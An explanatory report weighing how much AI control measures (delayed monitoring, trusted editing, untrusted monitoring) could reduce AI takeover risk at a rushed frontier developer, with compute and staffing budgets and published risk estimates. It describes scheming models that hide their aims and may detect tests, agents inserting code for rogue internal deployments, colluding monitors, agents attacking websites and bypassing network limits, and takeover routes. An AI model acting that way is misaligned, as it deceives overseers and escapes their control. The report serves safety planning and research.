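# How much AI control measures can cut takeover risk at a rushed frontier developer

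## What AI control measures are and why a rushed developer might use them

AI control is a set of safeguards meant to keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if the system is working against the company that built it. Software firms protect themselves from dishonest employees in a similar way, by having a colleague review code before it goes live and by giving no one access to everything. Control matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, because they increasingly use AI agents to build the next model. These agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, with access to real tools and computers.

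These companies race each other. A company's lead is the time by which it is ahead of its nearest competitor, and its slack is the part of that lead it is willing to spend on safety. The hard case is the rushed developer, which has only weeks of slack and gives safety a small share of its computing power, or compute. Advocates of control think that even such a company could adopt the measures and would be much safer if it did. How much safer depends first on the threats the measures have to counter.

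### Misalignment, scheming and takeover

An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an early version of a leading chatbot, which told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". This counts as misalignment simply because nobody intended it. Later cases have been more serious. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes among them AI agents that tried to hack government websites and outside companies.

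Scheming is the narrower case in which an AI hides its misaligned aims from the developer so that it can act on them later. A coding agent would be scheming if it wrote good code for months to avoid being retrained, while waiting for a day when nobody was checking. The chatbot wasn't scheming, because it made its threats openly. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares scheming to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers his tracks, so that from the outside he looks as honest as his colleagues and better at the job.

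This makes scheming hard to measure. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, to train two of its models against "covert actions", meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. This roughly thirtyfold drop is ambiguous because a model that had only learned to conceal its scheming would produce the same figures, and OpenAI also found that the models were more often aware of being tested after the training.

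AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will. One much-discussed route runs through the developer itself. An AI that helps to train its successor passes on its own aims, the successor does the same with greater ability, and some generations later the systems that run the data centres no longer answer to people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* names the loop a "misalignment cycle". (The handoff of its title is the point at which people leave the development and oversight of later AI systems to AI.)

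Many official documents use the term "loss of control" instead, which is less clearly defined. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the definitions in use, placed the scenarios on scales of severity and persistence, and found that even the two definitions with the broadest expert backing differ on whether people might regain control afterwards. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition that includes cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Takeover is at the far end of both scales, though it need not mean extinction. The probability of losing control is therefore different from the probability of takeover, and a reader needs to know which one an estimate refers to.

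### Good aims, or limits on bad ones

Alignment is meant to give an AI good aims, while control measures limit what it can do in case its aims are bad. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, a GPT-4-era essay that set out the control approach, presents the two as successive lines of defence, so a scheming model causes a catastrophe only if both fail.

Control is attractive in practice because a developer can be confident of it without knowing what a model is after, which confidence in alignment would require. Good behaviour is poor evidence of a model's goals, since a scheming model behaves well too. For control, the developer only has to know what the model could get away with, and it can learn a lot about that by having skilled people try to defeat the control measures. Redwood Research thinks this is roughly as hard as testing a company's defences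 against human attackers, which takes competent people and the company's backing but no scientific breakthrough.

Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, describe Google DeepMind's plan to use alignment as the primary defence and control as a further layer in case alignment is imperfect. They liken control to a driving instructor with a second set of pedals. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes control as safeguards outside the model that would let a company use even an arbitrarily misaligned one. The essay argues for betting instead that developers can detect misalignment and train it away. Control does not depend on that bet, which is a large part of its appeal to anyone who doubts that developers can do this.

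Controlling AI differs from guarding against dishonest staff in ways that make it both harder and easier. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told 80,000 Hours in February 2025 that probably less than 1% of Google's employees are spies, so a second employee who reviews a sensitive action is very likely honest. But if one copy of an AI model is scheming, the other copies probably are too. Control is easier in that the developer decides almost entirely what an AI sees and whom it can talk to, while human spies can talk to each other after work. The developer can also put the same model through a staged temptation thousands of times and learn something about every copy from a single failure.

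Leaving a suspect model switched off would be even safer, but Shlegeris doubts that companies will do so. He would be surprised if the evidence had brought the probability of scheming below 5% by the time the models are dangerous, and he expects companies to deploy them anyway, perhaps because a more careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic's essay similarly argues that with a competitive industry, little regulation and large potential benefits, nobody can count on early human-level systems being delayed until researchers understand alignment properly. For a company in that position, the realistic alternative to control may be running the same model with fewer safeguards.

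### Three ways to check an agent that writes code

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to speed up the software that assigns computing jobs in its data centre. The agent changes several hundred lines of code, and nearly all of the changes do what the developer asked. A few would let copies of the agent run on the developer's machines without anyone's knowledge or permission. The literature calls this a rogue internal deployment.

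Those few lines matter because they are inside the company. An AI that escapes to the open internet has no money and must find computers to run on, as Shlegeris points out, whereas the company may have enough compute to run 100,000 copies. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a draft plan for a company in the lead, ranks secret tampering with future models as the gravest threat before handoff, and treats a rogue internal deployment as a step towards it. Besides hidden deployments, Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) lists other ways the same agent could do harm, including quietly degrading safety research and causing direct harm such as stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model.

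Control measures divide the available models into two classes. A trusted model is one the developer judges too weak to scheme successfully, so the developer can use it as a checker. An untrusted model is capable enough that nobody can rule out scheming. Trust is based on weakness rather than good character and covers only malice, so a trusted model can still make mistakes or be tricked. Redwood Research classed GPT-4 as trusted and called its confidence in that judgment a central assumption. It wrote that it would be much more pessimistic about control if every model above the level of GPT-3 were colluding against its developer.

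**Monitoring** means that a checker reads what the agent does and raises an alert when an action looks harmful. The first checker is usually a trusted model, because no company has enough people to read everything. Shlegeris describes the process that follows as an escalating series of investigations. The model refers the most suspicious actions to a more expensive check, a person looks briefly at what remains, and the few that still look bad go to a team that can study them at length.

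The monitor can check new code before or after it goes live. In delayed review, the code goes live at once and the monitor reads the record afterwards. This causes no delay and is good enough for reversible damage. In real-time blocking, the code doesn't go live until the monitor has checked it. Shah and Flynn reserve blocking for particularly high-risk actions. The agent's few bad lines surely qualify, since finding them the next morning may be too late.

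By June 2026 Google DeepMind had built a prototype delayed monitor and had analysed a million coding tasks. Most of the alerts came from agents that had misunderstood a request or been too eager to fulfil it, with no hostile intent. That is reassuring about the agents, but it also means that reviewers must check many innocent cases to find a guilty one. The number of tasks analysed doesn't show how well a monitor protects. That depends on its coverage (the share of AI activity it monitors), its detection rate (the share of harmful actions within coverage that it flags, which Shah and Flynn call recall) and timely response (the chance that somebody stops a flagged action before the harm is done). The few bad lines will do their harm if any one of these falls short.

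In **trusted editing**, a trusted model reads the agent's change before anyone runs it and corrects any passage that looks suspicious. In the example, the unrecorded copies never start, and the rest of the agent's work survives. No person has to review each case, which suits a company short of reviewers. But the trusted model corrects only the problems it notices, and because it is less capable than the agent, its corrections may reduce the quality of the work.

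**Untrusted monitoring** uses one untrusted model to check another, often a second copy of the same model. The checker can read a change before or after it goes live, and it reports anything suspicious to people through the same steps. Developers might use it because a trusted model may be too weak to see what is wrong with a clever piece of code, while a copy of the model that wrote the code is not. But if the model that wrote the code is scheming, the checker very probably is too, and Redwood Research warns that simply asking such a model whether an action is safe offers no real protection.

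The developer therefore has to make dishonesty risky for the checker, which it can do by mixing in many staged cases whose answers it already knows. A copy that approves the few bad lines cannot be sure whether it has helped the other copy or failed a test, and a test is much more likely because real opportunities are rare. Experiments are needed to determine how much this deters a model that is good at telling tests from real work.

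### The claim and what it needs

The strongest version of the claim about rushed developers is that control measures need so few resources that developers would use them even in a race, and that they would still remove a large part of the takeover risk. Both parts need checking together, because a measure may need few resources only because it does very little.

Shlegeris comes close to the claim when he says that the field knows "a list of 40 things", none of which seem that hard, and that a company that did them would probably have little of the problem left. He also says he has become far less hopeful about how much companies have the time or appetite to do. This is an informed judgement by a leading advocate rather than a measurement.

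Redwood Research also made its original argument about a different sort of company, so the case for control at a rushed developer can't rely on several of its assumptions. Redwood assumed that the developer would treat control as a core priority, and expected a gap of one to three years between the leading companies and the others who would impose serious risk. It excluded arbitrarily powerful AIs. It also counted catching an AI in the act as a success, because the company would then be far more likely to shut the model down. A company with a rival a few weeks behind might see the same evidence and carry on.

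The AI2040 roadmap is more pessimistic. It describes a responsible leading developer, one to twelve months ahead, whose management would slow down for several months to reduce the risk, and still calls takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome. This is compatible with the claim that control measures could remove "a large part of the risk". For example, using invented figures, a plan that reduced the risk from 80% to 55% would remove almost a third of it, but takeover would still be more likely than not. The claim therefore means little without knowing how large the risk was to begin with and which part of it the measures could reduce.

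For a particular rushed developer, then, the claim stands or falls with the answers to these questions:

1. How many weeks, how much compute and how many people does the company really give to safety?
2. How likely is takeover if it uses no control measures at all?
3. How much of that risk comes from AIs scheming inside the company before handoff, where control can reach them, and how much arises elsewhere or later?
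4. What do the measures cost in compute, delay and lost usefulness, and does the budget cover it?
5. Are there enough competent people to examine the flagged cases, and can they do it before the harm is done?
6. Can a red team, a group of people who play the part of the scheming AI, test the safeguards properly in a few weeks?
7. Do the measures still cover most AI activity once staff under deadline begin to ask for exceptions, and does the company act on what it catches?
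8. What is the maximum controllable capability, the highest at which control still works at a bearable cost, and how soon will the company's models pass it?
9. With all of this put together, how far does the risk of takeover fall, and how wide is the range of honest answers?
10. Would the same weeks buy more safety if the company spent them on something else?

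## Setting the budget in weeks, compute and staff

The resources a rushed developer can put into safety are time, compute and staff. Anyone estimating how much control measures could achieve there should set an amount for each resource before looking at the measures, because a company that can carry out only three precautions gets little benefit from a list of forty sensible ones.

Time is the number of weeks the company can delay its next model, and compute is a percentage of the company's total over a stated period. Staff means people who can work on the problem full-time, so a hundred researchers who worry about misalignment but have other jobs hardly count. The budget should also include how much inconvenience the rest of the company will tolerate, because a team with plenty of compute may still lose a safeguard the first time it disrupts someone's work. This tolerance is hard to quantify.

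### Four levels of caution

*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes four regimes that a safety effort might have to work in. The most cautious is the "safety case" regime, named after the written argument that a system is safe enough to use. Shlegeris usually takes it to mean that the developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% if the model tries pretty hard to get round the safeguards. AI would pose very little risk overall if every developer worked this way, but he doubts that competition will let companies keep to this standard.

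If a model can escape only by trying hard, and a hard attempt has a 5% chance of success, the overall chance of escape is 1% or less only if the chance of a hard attempt is 20% or less. A developer that put the chance of a hard attempt at 50% would have to reduce the 5% to 2%. Both the 5% and 1% figures concern escape, which happens much earlier than takeover and is much easier to recover from.

The next two regimes are the relevant ones for a rushed developer. A rushed reasonable developer takes the danger seriously but is too hurried to implement safeguards carefully or err on the side of caution. A rushed unreasonable developer is bad at implementing safeguards and unwilling to put much effort into them. Shlegeris calls these regimes much riskier and gives no target figures for them. His last regime is existential war, in which a developer is indifferent between AI takeover and defeat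 by its enemy, and so should accept far more risk than anyone would in peacetime.

Two rushed developers with the same safety budget can get very different amounts of safety from it, depending on how they choose their measures, as Shlegeris explains in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. A reasonable company under pressure will spend its four weeks, or its 3%, on the measures that reduce risk most for the resources they use. An unreasonable company may act mainly to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, and will then choose the measures that please them. Such a company has no general safety budget that someone could redirect with a better argument.

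In an intermediate case, employees who understand the threat may have some bargaining power, for example because they could resign, and management may agree to changes up to a certain total cost. If those employees choose the changes, the money is about as well spent as in the reasonable company. An estimator should therefore count only the resources that people who understand the threat can direct, which may be much less than the company's published safety spending.

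### Ten people with 3% of the compute

Shlegeris describes one version of the unreasonable company in detail. Ten of its employees are really concerned about catastrophic misalignment. The company claims to care about AI risk in general but doesn't take misalignment very seriously, and takes scheming even less seriously. Like many startups, it lets people do things without asking for much permission, so the ten are fairly free to build what they like. But they have little political capital, and they will keep their jobs only as long as leaving them alone is easier than firing them.

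The team can use only measures that need little compute and are easy for the rest of the company to comply with. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the team having 3% of the company's compute, and he expects the company to roll back anything that makes someone else's work harder. The team can still run something complicated if nobody outside the team has to deal with the complexity. For example, it could run a monitor, however elaborate, that reads records the company already keeps, but it could not require every engineer to wait for approval.

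The 3% has to cover more than control. *Ten people on the inside* gives the team three jobs: producing evidence of danger that might change minds, implementing safeguards, and doing alignment research towards a model that people could reasonably defer to. How the team should divide its effort depends on the company's position in the race. If several careless companies are level, Shlegeris would have the team concentrate on preventing a catastrophe at its own company and leave generally useful research to others. If one careless company is well ahead, he suggests that responsible companies behind it might do research that the leader's ten people can import, which would let the team do more without hiring anyone.

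Commenters on the post disputed the 3% figure. One, whom the others call Zac, thought Shlegeris far overestimated the influence and resources of safety staff at such a company. Another defended the figure and says he had persuaded Shlegeris to raise it to 3%. He is almost certainly Ryan Greenblatt, with whom Shlegeris developed many of the post's ideas. He started from headcount: such a company might have about 1,000 researchers, so ten people would get 1% of the compute. He went higher because some of what those ten want, such as monitoring how staff use the models internally, is obviously reasonable and easy to justify on several grounds.

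The 0.3% estimate comes from a commenter called Rohin, who draws on experience at Google and is apparently Rohin Shah, co-author of the Google DeepMind plan for securing AI agents. He started from 1% and lowered it because safety teams use less compute than capabilities teams, and because the company presumably values their work less, or its other researchers would already be doing it. He could imagine a well-chosen group getting about 1%, but saw no reason to assume that the ten would be well chosen.

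Another reply compared 3% with OpenAI's promise to give its former superalignment team a fifth of the compute it had secured by that date, spread over four years. The commenter thought 3% was probably more, and the arithmetic supports this. The promise amounts to 5% of the original compute each year. If the company's total compute doubles every year, that is 2.5% of the total in the second year and about 0.6% in the fourth. OpenAI also broke the promise, according to the commenter, and a careless company is unlikely to be more generous.

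On this evidence, 3% of compute looks like the top of the range for a careless company, and 0.3% to 1% is more plausible. But Rohin did not think his disagreement about compute mattered much, because a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%. His main objection was that "approximately zero useful things" leave everyone else's workflow untouched. Another commenter agreed, because software inside a company often barely works, and people who have moved on to the next task will want some benefit before they risk breaking it.

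The objection is strong because it applies at any level of compute. Someone defending the scenario, probably Shlegeris himself, replied that Google's production systems are more complicated than most and that the ten people would work mainly on AI used inside the company. Rohin explained elsewhere in the replies that his objection covered things as ordinary as having to bother other people for information. He thinks information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people. He said he might be relying too much on his experience at Google, but he would bet that more staff at Anthropic and OpenAI would mostly agree with this than mostly disagree.

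Further replies describe how the position could get worse. The company might isolate its teams from one another, so that the safety team would have to ask each risky project to audit itself. It might conclude that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble, and stop hiring them. Or automation might let a small trusted group do the important work in secret, and the ten might not know what they were supposed to guard.

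Rohin made one exception, for delayed monitoring of AI used inside the company. He thought it would make some workflows harder, though probably not by much, and that the team could combine it with analysis the company wanted. Google DeepMind's prototype of June 2026 is a monitor of this kind. So the two sides agree on one measure that a small team could persuade its colleagues to accept, but not on a second. Real-time blocking would be a poor candidate because it makes people wait.

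Shlegeris has moved some way towards the critics' view. In the later Redwood Research essay, he still thinks it reasonably likely that a small number of people implementing techniques that need few resources will be an important source of risk reduction. But he is less keen on this approach than he was, and more interested in pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices.

### How many weeks

The ten people cannot delay anything, so their company's slack is zero. They do have calendar time, since they can work while the company carries on. Saying that a team "has four weeks" can confuse the two. With four weeks of slack, the company holds back a dangerous model while the team prepares, but with four weeks of calendar time, it proceeds on schedule whether or not the team is ready.

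In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts possible futures by how much time and political will they leave for safety, and gives each a takeover risk, ranging from 7% to 75%. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and allows about ten years. It resembles the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company works with limited compute and minimal support, much like Shlegeris's team of ten. In Plan E, there is almost no dedicated safety effort.

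The alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* also covers Plan C, with the leading company one to twelve months ahead. This range is wider than Greenblatt's but isn't an independent check on it, because he appears to be one of the two people whose ideas the roadmap presents. Under Plan D, according to the roadmap, the company may keep training more capable systems whatever its safety team does, which again means no slack.

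The budget can't include the whole of any of these leads, because slack is only the part of a lead that the company uses. The roadmap recommends holding some of the lead back so that the AIs that take over the work after handoff don't have to rush too. If a company with a one-month lead uses three quarters of it, it has about three weeks of slack. The rushed developer is therefore at the very bottom of Plan C, and would be in Plan D if its management lost patience.

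A company can also use up slack without stopping work. Redwood Research suggests measuring the burden of a safeguard by how much it slows all of the company's work, and gives a 20% slowdown as an example. At that rate, the company makes sixteen weeks of progress in twenty weeks, which uses up four weeks of slack. A permanent safeguard that slows work by 2% would take almost four years to use up the same amount, so a rushed developer might accept dozens of tiny delays but refuse a single large one.

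### What companies gave up in 2026

The pauses of 2026 are the best evidence of how much delay frontier developers will accept. After OpenAI found in July that its agents had probably attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, it paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the pause lasted two weeks and covered training aimed at deployment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, and the company began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

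Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that same summer. Training environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. The pause doesn't seem to have delayed Anthropic's products much. 9to5Mac reported the release of Claude Fable 5.1 the day after the post, and Reuters reported the release of Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

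OpenAI's September pause went further, covering all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of the company's most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), traced the pause to an agent that got past network restrictions during training on 20 September. The Associated Press instead connected it with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. No resumption had been reported by early October. Reuters meanwhile reported that OpenAI was shelving the next version of Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests.

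These cases support a budget of two to four weeks for a company that has just had a serious scare. A lower figure may suit other companies. OpenAI's pauses followed serious incidents, so they are weak evidence of what a company would give up in response to an argument alone. The August pauses were also partial, and two weeks without one type of training may delay the next model by less than two weeks. And since OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work that summer, each lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone.

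The open-ended September pause, however, is some evidence that slack can grow when the danger becomes hard to deny. An estimate for a rushed developer could reasonably include two figures for time, one for an ordinary month and one for the month after an incident.

### Turning a percentage into money and model usage

Percentages of compute are hard to judge until they are converted into amounts of work. Suppose a hypothetical company spends $13 billion a year on compute, or $1 billion every four weeks. Its safety team has ten people and four weeks before the company starts using a more capable model internally, and it has no power to delay that date. The team's colleagues will accept delayed monitoring but little else.

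Suppose the company uses a fifth of its compute, worth $200 million over the four weeks, to run AI agents on its own research and engineering. If the agents cost $5 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), they process 40 trillion tokens. A trusted model is smaller and cheaper, and in this example it costs a tenth as much, or 50 cents per million tokens. The team wants it to read everything the agents do, once.

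| Share of company compute | Money over four weeks | Tokens the trusted model can read | Share of the agents' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $30 million | 60 trillion | All of it, with $10 million left over |
| 1% | $10 million | 20 trillion | Half |
| 0.3% | $3 million | 6 trillion | 15% |

Under these assumptions, the dispute about compute matters more than Rohin's remark suggests. A team with 3% of the compute can read all of the agents' work and have compute left for other work, while a team with 0.3% can read only about a seventh of it. The smaller team could sensibly start with the agents that have access to the training code or the systems that assign computing jobs. That is useful safety work, as Rohin said, but most of the agents' work would go unread.

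The break-even point is the agents' share of compute multiplied by the monitor's price relative to theirs, whatever the size of the company or the price of tokens. Here it is a fifth times a tenth, or 2%. Both factors can change quickly. If the company comes to rely more on its agents and gives them half of its compute, reading everything takes 5% of compute, and even the team with 3% can read only 60% of the work. If the only monitor good enough for the job costs as much as the agents, reading everything once takes as much compute as the agents themselves use. The team's other jobs also need compute. If half of the 3% goes to alignment research and collecting evidence, the rest is enough to read three quarters of the agents' work in the original example.

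Staff time is more limited than compute. Ten people working five days a week for four weeks provide 200 working days. Even a 0.3% compute budget provides $15,000 for each of those days, and a 3% budget provides $150,000. If building the monitor and connecting it to the company's records takes half of the team's time, 100 working days remain for everything else, including reviewing every alert that a person must check. More compute would let the monitor read more and raise more alerts, but the team would have no more time to review them.

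## Choosing a starting estimate of takeover risk

The starting estimate is the probability of AI takeover if the rushed developer uses no control measures but its situation is otherwise the same. It still has a competitor a few weeks behind and does whatever alignment work it would have done anyway. Control reduces the risk from this starting point, so an error in the estimate also affects the final answer. Measures that remove a quarter of the risk lower it by ten percentage points if it starts at 40%, but by only a quarter of a point if it starts at 1%.

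Few published figures answer exactly this question. People often quote them as "p(doom)", an informal name for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a chart that collects them, warns that they aren't strictly comparable because their definitions of doom, time periods and conditions differ.

An estimate can triple depending on which outcome it covers. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave 22% for AI takeover and 15% for takeover by AI systems that humans themselves had built. Estimates also depend on the period they cover. Globaia points out that industrial safety thresholds measure risk per year or per event, whereas p(doom) is a single probability for the whole of civilisation. A risk of 2% a year over ten years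 is about the same as a p(doom) of 18%.

The starting estimate for a rushed developer should be the probability of AI takeover over a period long enough to include a takeover that starts at the company and finishes years later. It should also be conditional on the company building AI that could take over. This condition probably makes the biggest difference, because a forecaster who doubts that anyone will build such AI soon can give a tiny p(doom) without believing that a rushed developer would be safe.

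### The published estimates

Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, gives a separate takeover risk for each of his five plans. His colleague Shlegeris gave a single range in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2040*, gave his view in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report much lower figures in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, for which they brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group were all experts in relevant fields, and the sceptical group were mainly superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events.

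| Source | Outcome | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | AI takeover | Plan A: international cooperation, about ten years | 7% |
| Greenblatt | AI takeover | Plan E: almost no dedicated safety effort | 75% |
| Shlegeris, 2023 | AI takeover | Powerful AI within ten years, and labs follow a basic safety plan | 10–20% |
| *AI 2040* alignment roadmap | AI takeover | Responsible leader, 1–12 months ahead | "arguably the most likely outcome" |
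| Kokotajlo, in 80,000 Hours | Loss of control | Companies and countries keep racing | Over 50% |
| Kokotajlo, in 80,000 Hours | Total catastrophe | Plan A of *AI 2040* | About 15% |
| Concerned experts, in Rosenberg and colleagues | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, in Rosenberg and colleagues | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |

### What the higher estimates assume

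A rushed developer falls between the two ends of Greenblatt's range, at the bottom of Plan C or in Plan D. The range runs from 7% under Plan A, with extensive investment in safety and slow, controlled growth in AI capabilities, to 75% under Plan E, with so little safety work that the best thing anyone can do is build political will. In Plan C, the company hurries towards a handoff that may be "janky". In Plan D, a small team tries to get useful research done and prepare a handoff that is at least plausibly safe.

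The starting estimate should be the risk in Plan D with the control measures removed. The team in Plan D already spends compute on reducing the danger. If some of that compute goes to control, Plan D's risk already reflects part of control's benefit, and subtracting the full benefit would count that part twice. The risk without control should be higher than Plan D's but somewhat below Plan E's 75%, because the company keeps its alignment work and Plan E has almost none.

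The plan letters can also mislead, because *AI 2040* and Greenblatt use "Plan D" for different scenarios. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the D in *AI 2040* stands for "do nothing" or "default", and that under this plan the companies race as fast as they can. That is closer to Greenblatt's Plan E than to his Plan D.

Shlegeris's 10 to 20% also assumes that companies take precautions. He was estimating the risk if labs deployed transformative AI (AI that changes the world drastically) within ten years, after roughly following the plan he had proposed. Under that plan, developers use AI to help them judge the work of other AIs, and they train their models on staged situations in which a catastrophic action seems possible. He thought companies would probably do something riskier. The starting estimate for a company with no time to carry out the plan properly should therefore be above his range,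 or at least at the top of it.

He later regretted presenting the plan so calmly. He wrote that he had lost sight of how terrible a 10 to 20% chance of takeover is, and that it is totally unacceptable for labs to impose that risk on the world by themselves. He suggested that people worried about takeover might aim for enough coordination to reduce the overall risk to about 1%.

*AI 2040* is more pessimistic about a company that is better placed than the rushed developer, and it expects real companies to behave much less reasonably than that one. By that reasoning, a company with three weeks of slack should be in even more danger. However, the "most likely outcome" might have a probability of only 35% if there are four or five possible outcomes.

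Kokotajlo argues that developers couldn't rely on testing and fixing to find the worst faults, because a misaligned AI might be scheming. He thinks that in a race, people could soon be dealing with a kind of AI that another AI had invented the week before, with its research too complicated for them to follow. What they had learned about the earlier kind might no longer apply. He also expects some safety techniques to slow down training or running an AI, a delay that a company moving at full speed can't accept. He thinks a few months is probably too short to solve these problems, and he isn't sure ten years would be enough.

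Estimates can differ by a factor of two even between people who work together. 80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, while Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover under a similar plan at 7%. Part of the difference may be that "total catastrophe" could include disasters other than takeover.

### What the gap between two plans can show

Greenblatt puts takeover risk at 75% under Plan E and 7% under Plan A. This drop of 68 percentage points, or about nine tenths, is the combined effect of several differences between the plans, so it doesn't show that good safety measures, including control, can remove most of the risk. Plan A has ten years for the work, while a rushed developer has a few weeks. The plans also differ in political will, security against theft, and how much alignment research people do.

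Comparing two neighbouring plans reduces this problem without removing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 70% under one plan and 50% under the next. If better alignment research accounts for 8 of the 20 percentage points and extra time for another 7, control accounts for only 5. Without this breakdown, we could conclude only that control removes at most 20 points.

Even that upper limit holds only if nothing else in the more careful plan increases the risk. A delay, for example, might let a more careless competitor overtake the company. If the delay added 5 points to the risk and control were the only other difference between the plans, control would have removed 25 points, more than the 20-point gap.

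The level of danger may also differ between plans from the start. In the tabletop games that Kokotajlo describes to 80,000 Hours, national leaders often let the situation get out of control, then reversed course after a specific incident, such as an AI escaping from its data centre. If real political will arises in the same way, the most careful plans will tend to be adopted where AIs have already proved dangerous. The gap in takeover risk between plans would then understate how much the extra care reduces that risk.

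There is also no single correct way to divide a reduction in risk between alignment work and control. Suppose the risk is 60% with neither, 30% with either one alone, and 15% with both. Control removes 30 percentage points if the company adds it first, but only 15 if the company has already done the alignment work. The smaller figure is the right one for the rushed developer, because it does its alignment work with or without control.

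The gap is still useful for catching exaggerated claims about control. If someone accepts Greenblatt's figures, believes that nothing in the package does harm, and thinks the two worlds are otherwise alike, they can't consistently claim that control alone removes more risk than the entire package does.

### Why some people think the risk is far lower

The two groups' estimates in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues differed by a factor of more than 160. Some of that gap may come from disagreement about whether anyone will build AI that could take over. Neither estimate assumes that a rushed developer succeeds in building such AI, and adding that assumption can raise both.

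Suppose a sceptic sees a 10% chance that a rushed developer builds such AI this century. If the sceptic's overall estimate of takeover risk is 0.12%, their estimate of the risk if the AI is built can be at most 1.2%, since 10% of 1.2% is 0.12%. For a concerned expert who puts the same chance at 50% and the overall risk at 20%, the limit is 40%. These limits differ by a factor of 33, compared with about 167 for the overall estimates.

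Sceptics can doubt the speed of progress as well as the danger. In *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Dwarkesh Patel interviews Greenblatt, who expects AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031, and whose median guess is that four or five years' worth of progress would then happen in one. Patel had long doubted that human-level AI would lead so quickly to superintelligence, because he expected shortages of compute and of data from human experts to slow it down. Afterwards he thought Greenblatt had made a pretty good case that the speed-up was plausible. If Patel's original view is right, people will have longer to study each generation of AI before the next arrives, and the risk should be lower.

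Patel and Greenblatt also argued at length over whether the kind of cheating seen in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test, could grow into superintelligences joining forces to take over the world. Kokotajlo concedes that the goal seems to have been short-term, since the AI was apparently just trying to get a high score. But he expects AIs' goals to become longer-term as their tasks get longer. Training now grades an AI after a day's work or less, while a future AI might run a whole company and be judged on its annual profit. The attack is good evidence that an AI will break rules to achieve its goals, but it provides little evidence about whether future AIs will seek lasting power.

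Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* raises a different objection, about the arithmetic rather than AI. A takeover requires several things to happen, each with its own probability, and people's intuitions tend to go wrong when they multiply such probabilities. One low probability is enough to make the product low. If people are unsure of every probability, there are many ways for at least one to be low, so worlds with little risk are more likely than they seem.

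Suppose takeover requires that an AI is capable enough, that it is misaligned and that nobody stops it. For each condition, we don't know whether the true probability is 90% or 10%, and both seem equally likely. This gives eight equally likely combinations. The takeover risk is 73% in the one where all three probabilities are 90%, about 8% in three others, and below 1% in the remaining four. The average risk over all eight is 12.5%, even though takeover is very unlikely in half of them.

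Bates's point matters for how people describe their uncertainty, but it doesn't by itself lower the starting estimate. A forecaster who gave each step a 50% chance and multiplied would get exactly the average in the example. That average is the relevant number for someone deciding whether to adopt control measures. The spread affects how much they can expect the measures to help, because there is almost no risk to remove in half of these worlds and a great deal in one of them.

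### Where the numbers come from

All of these estimates are personal judgements. There has never been an AI takeover, so nobody can check whether people who give it a 20% chance are right about one time in five, as one can with weather forecasters. Even a formal calculation like the one above relies on somebody's judgement for its inputs.

The closest evidence to an experiment comes from about 100 tabletop games that Kokotajlo describes. In most, players play governments, companies and AIs, and start a few months before AI automates AI research. By the end, the players have usually let the AIs improve themselves and take charge of more and more, so misaligned AIs could easily take over. About ten games began instead with the United States and China having informally agreed to something like Plan A. These went much better on average, though a couple ended in takeover.

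The games can't show how likely misalignment is, because the person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned. They give some reason to think that misaligned AIs would often succeed in taking over if people were racing, but this evidence is weak. Kokotajlo's team ran some of the games as research for its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, so the results unsurprisingly resemble that scenario.

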